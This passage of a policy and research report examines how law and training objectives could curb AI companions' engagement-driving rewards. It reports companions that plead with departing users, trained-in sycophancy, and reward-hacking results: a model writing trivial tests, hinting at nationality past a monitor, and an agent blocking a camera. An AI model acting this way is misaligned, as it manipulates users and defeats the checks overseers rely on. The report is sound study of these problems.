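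The ban also fits lonely adults poorly, because loneliness isn't one of the vulnerabilities it lists. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop during the interaction. For example, a man might download an AI companion out of curiosity and come to depend on it after a divorce six months later. They argue that the AI Act doesn't suit the timing, intent or relational character of such harms. An authority could try to apply the ban on manipulation instead, but it would have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique, and ordinary warmth probably isn't one.

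The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, national authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment, so a court could take a different view of the reward example.

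### EU rules on addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry other people's content. Article 28 requires online platforms accessible to minors, except those run by small firms, to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty in July 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). An earlier consultation draft proposed keeping minors away from virtual items with random or gambling-like features, according to Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *European Consumer Summit 2025*.

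Article 28 doesn't require proof of a particular reward schedule, but it covers only online platforms, which distribute their users' content to the public. An app where people publish characters for others to chat with might qualify, while a private chat with a single built-in companion probably wouldn't.

One DSA case concerned largely predictable rewards. TikTok Lite users earned points for tasks such as watching videos and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened an investigation in 2024, and TikTok withdrew the scheme within months. The case would have been much harder if the Commission had needed to prove that the rewards were unpredictable.

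Other cases have moved slowly. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* says TikTok had kept the addictive features that prompted the Commission's first investigation, which had not yet produced a decision. It attributes this to rules that lead to years of argument about whether harm was "significant" or manipulation "material", and favours clear prohibitions instead. In November 2026, the Commission was also examining Snapchat's design, according to Stanciuc.

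#### The Digital Fairness Act

The DFA would fill the gap left by the DSA's focus on platforms. Its general ban on deceptive and manipulative design would apply to every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. What an authority had to prove would depend on the design:

| Design | What the authority would have to show |
| --- | --- |
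| Paid loot box | The company sold it to a minor, hid the odds or gave players no way to disable it |
| Streak or similar feature | The company intended or should have foreseen compulsive use, and provided no off switch |
| Interface that traps or misleads people | It is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or is on a list of banned practices |

The Commission proposes a gambling-style rule for paid random items and a different rule for most other engagement features. This division seems sensible because the evidence about random rewards is strongest when people pay for them. The proposal would also ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An authority might apply that ban to an AI companion that keeps arguing when a user says goodbye, although the drafters seem to have had pop-ups and menus in mind.

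ITIF (2026) objects that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a rule about "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. The evidence for individual features is thin, but an off switch inconveniences users very little, so the Commission needs less evidence to require one than to impose a ban. The rule's vagueness is a more serious problem, because a company can't easily tell in advance which of an AI companion's behaviors would need a switch.

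The DFA is only a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council haven't taken positions on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

#### The EU KIDS Act

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, deals with AI companions most directly. It is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), providers of companions or general chatbots that minors can access would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

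The proposal doesn't require a payment, a prize or an irregular schedule. A companion that told a 13-year-old "I missed you" after every absence could break the rule, even though the child knew to expect the message. The authority would have to prove that dependence was likely, and Roeingh doubts that anyone can clearly separate attachment from dependence. The same companion might also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

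The EU KIDS Act would also stop these chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations by default, except for safety. This would make reward schedules harder to personalise, because a chatbot without access to past conversations can't be tailored to the compliments that bring a particular child back. But an app could still show every child the same random rewards. Roeingh also notes that the proposal doesn't expressly address model training, so it covers the behaviour that engagement training might produce but not the training itself.

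Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. None of these EU laws will apply in Great Britain, where the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices. A British authority relying on that Act would have to show that a tactic was likely to change a consumer's decision about the product, whether or not any reward was random.

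### China's draft rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to give them an easy way to leave an emotional companion. Later versions may differ.

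The two-hour reminder is the easiest of these rules to check, because an inspector only has to time a conversation. But someone who chats with a companion for 90 minutes five times a day, or seven and a half hours in total, might never see the reminder. The rule about design goals covers more kinds of behaviour but brings back the problem of intent, since a company could say its goal was to satisfy customers.

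The exit rule best fits the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied. It prohibits providers from obstructing users who want to leave, so an authority would have to prove the obstruction but not the companion's motive or reward schedule. Unlike the American reward clauses, it also protects adults.

### American product liability

Product liability law lets an injured person sue a company for selling a defective product, even if no legislature has named the dangerous design in advance. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that people suing chatbot companies typically claim that the design was defective, that the company failed to warn them, and that it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care.

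*Garcia* is the best-known example. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he had used a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to take his own life. Garcia argued that the companies should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for failing to prevent harm from foreseeable uses of the product.

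In May 2025 the court let product claims go ahead, but the judge treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*, the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero describes the decision a little more broadly, as a ruling that AI companions are products. A claim about random rewards would fit within the judge's limit more easily than one about what a character said.

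In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle *Garcia* and several related cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The judge then dismissed *Garcia*, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. No jury decided whether the app was defective. The May 2025 ruling is useful to later plaintiffs but doesn't bind other courts.

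#### The social media trials

Thousands of young people have brought similar claims against social media companies. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that plaintiffs in the federal cases challenged features such as endless scrolling, notifications and "reward mechanics" rather than other users' posts. The companies replied that they provide services, not products.

The first California state case to reach a jury involved a 19-year-old known as K.G.M. Bloomberg Law's *Snap Settles in Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported on 21 January that Snap had settled with her shortly before the trial in Los Angeles. The report predates any verdict, but even a clear win for a plaintiff in such a case would provide little evidence about reward schedules, because jurors consider several features together and don't have to decide how much harm each one caused.

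#### Proving a defect and its effect

In many states, a plaintiff suing over a defective design has to show that a safer design was feasible. This requirement suits variable rewards fairly well, because someone who became dependent on an app with random bonuses could point to the same app with fixed bonuses. Someone who became dependent on an AI's personality would find it harder to specify a safer version.

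The plaintiff must also prove that the design probably caused their own injury. If R₁ is the risk of harm with a feature and R₀ the risk without it, and the feature never protects anyone, the chance that it made the difference for a particular injured user is

(R₁ − R₀)/R₁.

Suppose 40 in 1,000 users develop a serious problem when rewards are random, compared with 30 in 1,000 when rewards are fixed. The random rewards then account for 10 of the 40 cases, or 25%. On those figures alone, each of the 40 users would probably lose a civil claim, which requires a probability above 50% that the random rewards caused the problem. To meet that standard, random rewards would have to more than double the risk. A regulator could still reasonably ban them, since this would prevent 10 cases for every 1,000 users.

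Lawsuits also let plaintiffs demand internal documents, which might reveal what a company's A/B tests showed. Gordon-Tapiero argues that courts can adapt general doctrines to new technology faster than legislatures can write new rules. One such doctrine, unjust enrichment, can force a company to give up profits it made unfairly at someone else's expense. Fraser and colleagues would go further and place a general duty of care on AI companion providers, which could cover harms that lawmakers did not anticipate when listing forbidden designs.

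But lawsuits compensate people only after they have been harmed, and only if the defendant can pay. Character.AI may be unable to pay, since it announced in October 2026 that it had filed for bankruptcy. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects a long period of litigation over the questions the settlements left open.

### The models compared

This table compares how the models would treat an AI companion. Some entries are predictions, because the two newest EU laws are only proposals and courts have rarely applied the others to chatbots.

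| Model | Main thing to prove | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling-style reward rule | The reward is unpredictable, sometimes with intent to increase engagement | Card draws, random bonus points | Fixed streaks, constant praise, most affection |
| EU AI Act | Exploitation or manipulation, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | AI-personalised rewards that exploit children | Draws with the same odds for everyone; many lonely adults |
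| Digital Services Act | A platform failed to protect minors adequately | Random or predictable rewards on platforms | Most private chatbots |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Depends on the design: a paid loot box, foreseeable compulsive use or manipulation | Loot boxes for minors, streaks without an off switch | Adults who leave features on; learned affection that no switch controls |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Simulated relationship likely to create dependence in minors | Constant or irregular affection towards minors | Adults; random rewards unrelated to a relationship |
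| China's draft rules | Addiction as a design goal, a missing reminder or an obstructed exit | Very long sessions, pleas not to leave | Frequent shorter sessions; unplanned reward patterns |
| US product liability | A defective design that probably caused the plaintiff's injury | Any design, including predictable rewards | Harm spread thinly over many users; harm nobody sues over |

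## Which training objectives would avoid producing these rewards?

Several training objectives would weaken the incentive to reward users unpredictably, but none of them alone would also prevent constant flattery. The best evidence from human studies favours asking users to judge a chatbot's replies after seeing the consequences. The easiest rule for an outsider to check is that a companion chatbot must not become more affectionate when its user tries to leave.

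### Leaving engagement signals out

The simplest option is to train on quality alone. Raters score each reply for accuracy, usefulness and tone, and the company never uses session length, message counts or return visits in training. A reply then gets no extra reward for bringing the user back, so training does not encourage the model to withhold praise or plead with a user who says goodbye.

The rule also has to cover how a company chooses between finished models. Suppose a company trains eight versions without engagement data, measures what share of users return to each, and releases the one with the highest share. If the versions' true return rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of eight will average about 1.4 points above the mean. Ten rounds could add about 14 points, provided each round starts from the version chosen in the last one and produces as much variation.

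The closest thing to a test with real users is Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta, in which the model trained without predicted heart reactions scored highest on helpfulness. But the experiment tested an approval signal and didn't examine how predictably praise arrived.

Removing usage data from training won't remove flattery if the raters enjoy being flattered. It also discards useful information. Chai got its best retention partly by avoiding replies that users asked to regenerate, and engineers can use a sudden rise in regeneration requests to spot a faulty update. A company could use these signals to diagnose faults without training on them, although staff who see retention figures daily may find them hard to ignore.

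### Shorter horizons

A company that does train on engagement could limit how much later engagement counts toward a reply's reward. If the discount factor γ is zero, a reply earns no credit for anything the user does later. An aloof message on Monday would then earn no credit for making Tuesday's compliment more exciting.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a version that keeps some foresight. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize

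r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the training reward for the action itself and the other terms are the rewards that follow. MONA replaces all the later terms with a single judgement:

r₀ + a₀.

Here a₀ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks that allow cheating over several steps:

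- Coding: A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the program easy to pass. It earned high training rewards and did badly on hidden tests. The MONA version earned less but did better on the hidden tests.
- Loans: A model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version made decisions that didn't depend on nationality.
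- Camera: An agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera so that it could score twice. The MONA agent didn't.

Withholding praise today to make it more valuable next week would be the same type of plan, so MONA should remove the incentive for it. However, none of the three tasks involved a user's feelings.

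In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender, the software that picks content for a feed. A version with a long horizon pushed users' tastes towards one spot, where users were easier to predict and so easier to engage. A version with a short horizon pushed tastes the same way but much less strongly, so shortening the horizon reduced the problem in that simulation without removing it.

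MONA also stops working if the overseer's approval depends on real consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by letting a fixed model make the decision and checking the result, the model they were training went back to hinting at nationality. A reward model that predicts next-day return would probably have the same flaw, because even if training optimized each reply separately, it would still reward replies that were likely to bring the user back the next day.

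Short horizons don't prevent sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because flattery is rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues got harmful flattery from training on conversations of only one or two exchanges. Suppose a rater gives 0.9 to a reply that calls a weak essay brilliant and 0.7 to one that explains its faults. Even with γ at zero, training favours the flattery by 0.2. If an overseer subtracted 0.4 for the flattery's effect on the student's writing and added 0.1 for the effect of the criticism, the scores would become 0.5 and 0.8, and training would favour the criticism. But the overseer would have to recognise and dislike flattery, and sycophancy arises because many raters don't.

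MONA can also make a model less capable, because the model won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until it turned out to be brilliant. That loss would matter for an agent working on hard problems, but less for a companion, which has little need for new ways to bring people back. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for future models whose plans people can't evaluate. For the systems of early 2025, they advised against using it and recommended closer monitoring first.

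### Path-specific objectives

A reply can lead to tomorrow's visit by more than one route:

reply → the user's problem is gone → the user returns → training reward

reply → the user grows more attached or anxious → the user returns → training reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training objectives that give no credit for effects that pass through "delicate state", meaning any part of the world for which designers can't easily specify a goal and which deliberate influence could easily harm. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs, and a user's attachment to an AI companion seems to be another.

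To score a reply a, the developer estimates the reward it would have earned if the user's attachment had developed as it would have after some default reply ā:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)].

U is the total later reward, and Z_ā is the user's attachment after the default reply. Suppose a cool reply raises the chance of a visit tomorrow by 5 percentage points because it leaves the user anxious, and lowers it by 2 points because it didn't help. If the effects simply add, ordinary training credits the reply with 3 points. A path-specific objective leaves out the gain from anxiety and credits the reply with −2, so the model would learn to avoid it.

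In one test, an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted, but a person stood on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and collected a reward of 10. A path-specific agent, with the person's position marked as delicate, took the long way round for a reward of 1. But random errors sometimes made this agent knock the person into the river, and it then took the short path. By analogy, an AI companion trained this way would have no incentive to make a user dependent, but it could still take advantage of a user who was already dependent.

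The other test simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Periodically, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst, much as a company keeps the winners of its A/B tests. The path-specific version changed the score that decided which recommenders survived. This slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but couldn't stop it, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their tastes somewhat.

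Farquhar, Carey and Everitt didn't mark users' loyalty as delicate, reasoning that it is fine to build loyalty through good service. That is sensible for a news feed but much harder to apply to an AI companion. The developer would have to decide where loyalty ends and dependence begins, and training would freely encourage whatever the developer counted as loyalty.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects that run over more than one step, because nobody can send a user one reply and observe the attachment that a different reply would have produced. A company would need to simulate its users, and any errors in the simulation would carry over into the training reward.

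### Judgements in hindsight

Raters usually judge a reply when they read it, so they have to guess whether the advice will turn out well. A chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a second model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice. Raters see that outcome before rating the reply. The chatbot can influence what raters expect but not the simulated outcome, as long as the simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

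The researchers tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot knows which of three sets have it. Training a small Llama model on immediate ratings from simulated customers raised their satisfaction but pushed their actual benefit below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions met requirements they didn't.

They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots and rate it before and after learning whether the product met their needs. Buyers could return the item, which the researchers counted as regret. The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

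| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given right after the chat are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would not know that one chatbot was misleading its customers. Hindsight training also slightly reduced sycophancy on a general test, from a score of 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

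Shopping outcomes are easy to judge because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. The consequences of a companion chatbot's replies may take months to appear, and two people might disagree about whether a close bond with it was a good outcome. Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage situations would need more adaptive simulations.

A cheaper alternative is to ask real users a week later whether they wish they had spent less time chatting. Someone who stayed up until two in the morning for one more compliment might well say yes, which would count against both an intermittent schedule and clinginess. But the users with the most regrets may have already quit. If 40 of 100 users quit because they regretted using the app, and six of the remaining 60 have regrets, a survey of current users would show a regret rate of 10% when the true figure is 46%. The company would need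 to contact former users as well, and some dependent users would still say they were happy.

Hindsight also conflicts with MONA, which forbids any feedback based on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such feedback can bring back cheating over several steps. For example, a companion scored on how simulated users feel next week might learn to exploit quirks in the simulation. Hindsight still seems the better choice for today's companions, because companies have documented models learning to flatter in training, but nobody has documented one learning to withhold affection as a long-term plan.

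### Penalties for changing the user

Instead of ignoring changes in the user, an objective can penalise them. Carroll and colleagues scored each recommendation three times, according to the user's current tastes, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had picked content at random. The objective was to maximize

engagement under current tastes + ν₁ × engagement under original tastes + ν₂ × engagement under "natural" tastes,

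where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight on the second and third scores. Say someone who used to enjoy cooking videos now mostly watches casino videos because of the feed. A casino video might score 1 for current tastes and 0 for the other two, while a cooking video scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the cooking video wins by 1.8 to 1. An ordinary engagement objective would choose the casino.

In the simulation, the penalty made a large difference:

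| Measure | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Short horizon, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement under current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Planning over a long horizon gave the worst combined score when the objective ignored changes in users, and the best when it penalised them. A rule that bans long horizons could therefore block a better objective. But the penalised systems were optimised for the combined score, so some of the improvement follows from how they were designed.

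With a long horizon, engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would accept a drop that large voluntarily.

A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated browsing histories. Training against this model still raised the true combined score from 3.36 to 15.52. The model ranked the systems correctly but estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than double the true figure. A company that relied on these estimates would have chosen the better system but underestimated how much harm the unpenalised one did.

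All the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to change them. The random recommender also has no clear equivalent for a companion, since a chatbot that picked its replies at random would be useless. A penalty on change could also discourage good changes, such as a shy person growing more confident. And an unpredictable reward schedule might make someone check an app more often without changing what they like, which a penalty on preference change would miss.

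### A limit on warmth at goodbyes

A more direct approach is to penalise the pattern that would worry a regulator most, affection that depends on whether the user is leaving:

maximize Q − λ × |w₁ − w₀|.

Q is the average quality of the replies, w₁ is the share of replies that are affectionate when the user seems about to leave, w₀ is the share at other times, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If w₁ is 0.6, w₀ is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the extra affection at goodbyes would have to raise average quality by more than 0.2 to be worth keeping.

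A model can avoid the penalty in several ways, and not all of them are good for the user.

| Behaviour | Rate when leaving | Rate otherwise | Penalty (λ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clingy at goodbyes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cold at goodbyes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Affectionate on most turns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Affectionate at random | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The penalty applies equally to coldness and clinginess, which is useful because a companion could also discourage people from leaving by sulking. But it doesn't address near-constant affection or affection that arrives at random. Of these four patterns, random affection is the closest to a slot machine's schedule, so the penalty would be a poor way to enforce a ban on variable rewards. It would instead address designs that discourage people from leaving, which are probably more harmful.

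The developer could penalise affection only when it delays a goodbye, so that friendly farewells aren't penalised. This would still miss tactics that aren't affectionate, such as the companion hinting that it has one more thing to say.

A model might also learn to express longing in ways that the software measuring warmth doesn't recognise. Something similar happened in the loan experiment, where the model hinted at nationality but almost never triggered the monitor that penalised mentions of it. The developer should therefore keep a separate test of warmth that isn't used in training.

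A penalty on the average gap can also be small when a few users face a large gap. If 2% of users face a gap of 0.4 and everyone else faces none, the average gap is 0.008 and the penalty is only 0.004. A cap on the gap for each user or type of user would protect that small group better, though estimating the two warmth rates for one person requires observing many goodbyes.

The most similar method to this constraint that has been tested is the penalty Carroll and colleagues tried on simulated recommenders. The arithmetic shows what the constraint would discourage, but not whether training would produce a model that satisfies it.

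### Written specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents about how they want their models to behave. These documents can change the training objective if raters or other models use them to score replies, because a reply that needlessly prompts another message then earns a lower reward.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec includes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have and says that the document plays a crucial role in training.

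| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and engagement | No optimizing for "non-beneficial time-on-site" | Claude should avoid "fostering excessive engagement" |
| Emotional bonds | Warm by default, without seeking a bond with the user | No exploiting emotions for engagement or revenue |
| Dependence | Treats emotional reliance as a safety risk | Grades attachment and reliance in conversations by severity |
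| Flattery | A default against sycophancy | Measures sycophancy |

The most important difference is in the first row. OpenAI's sentence is about what the company intends when it trains a model, and OpenAI says such commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour. Anthropic addresses the model's conduct, which anyone can test by talking to Claude. In another post, though, Anthropic says it wants to avoid exploitation that comes from training or from a company's business incentives, so its stated concern is wider than one model's behaviour.

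Both companies' promises depend on their own judgement of which time is "non-beneficial" and which engagement is "excessive". OpenAI regards daily return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, so it could select a model because it increases return visits and still say it had kept its promise. Anthropic would face the same difficulty with a user who talks to Claude for six hours a day and says it helps.

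OpenAI and Anthropic take fairly similar positions on emotional bonds. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang says that giving the assistant romantic interests or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI has trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians helped define what is unhealthy. Anthropic rates attachment, dependence and related problems on a scale from none to severe, which gives reviewers a more precise standard than "excessive".

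Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update the next spring. OpenAI says training can lag behind changes to the Spec or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The company usually writes the Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months later. It has released test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible and reports broad improvement over time, though this is partly because it judged older models by newer rules. Outsiders can also check models against published rules, as *SpecEval* does for several developers.

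### A clean model in a product with streaks

A company can put a model with an ideal training objective inside a product designed to bring people back. A login streak, for example, is ordinary software outside the model, so changing the training reward cannot remove it. OpenAI makes the same distinction when it says its Spec describes the model, "not the entire product".

Product features can also help. OpenAI has built break reminders into ChatGPT for long sessions, and these work regardless of how the company trained the model.

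A company that builds on another company's model can change the model's behaviour without retraining it. OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover a companion app whose developer pays to use the model. Subject to OpenAI's usage policies, the developer could instruct a character to sulk when people leave. The developer could also generate several replies and send the one most likely to keep the user talking, as Chai did. An inspector who looked only at how OpenAI had trained the model would miss both practices.

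### Evidence and verification

Most of the options with the best evidence are not the easiest to check from outside. A rank of 1 is best in each column. None of the studies measured whether an objective prevents an unpredictable schedule of user rewards, so the evidence ranks are based on tests of flattery, manipulation or changes in users.

| Option | Evidence | Why | Verification | What an outsider could check |
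| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindsight judgements | 1 | Study of 200 people | 3 | Later regret, through a separate survey |
| No engagement signals | 2 | Meta's test on real users, of a related signal | 4 | Training settings and A/B test records, with access |
| Shorter horizon | 3 | Language models on artificial tasks | 5 | Training code, with access |
| Penalty on preference change | 4 | Simulated users | 6 | Training code and the company's model of its users |
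| Path-specific objective | 5 | Simulated users, with some drift remaining | 7 | The same, plus the choice of default reply |
| Written specification | 6 | OpenAI's own tests, not specific to engagement | 2 | The model's behaviour, but not the company's intent |
| Limit on warmth at goodbyes | 7 | A calculation | 1 | Replies to the same conversation with and without a goodbye |

Some of these rankings are debatable. Meta's experiment involved far more people than the shopping study, but it tested approval signals and didn't measure whether users were better off. The limit on warmth ranks first for verification because a regulator can test the finished product without knowing anything about its training. A company could pass by adding a filter to a badly trained model, but that may be good enough for a regulator that cares only about how the product behaves toward people.

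The options also work better together. A company could keep engagement signals out of training and model selection, use later judgements to discourage flattery, and test the warmth gap before each release. It would still have to check separately whether the chatbot shows affection at random, since none of those steps directly prevents it. It should also keep records of its reward settings and A/B test criteria, because an auditor can't recover them from the model and because, under Colorado's draft rules, training choices can affect whether the law covers its chatbot.
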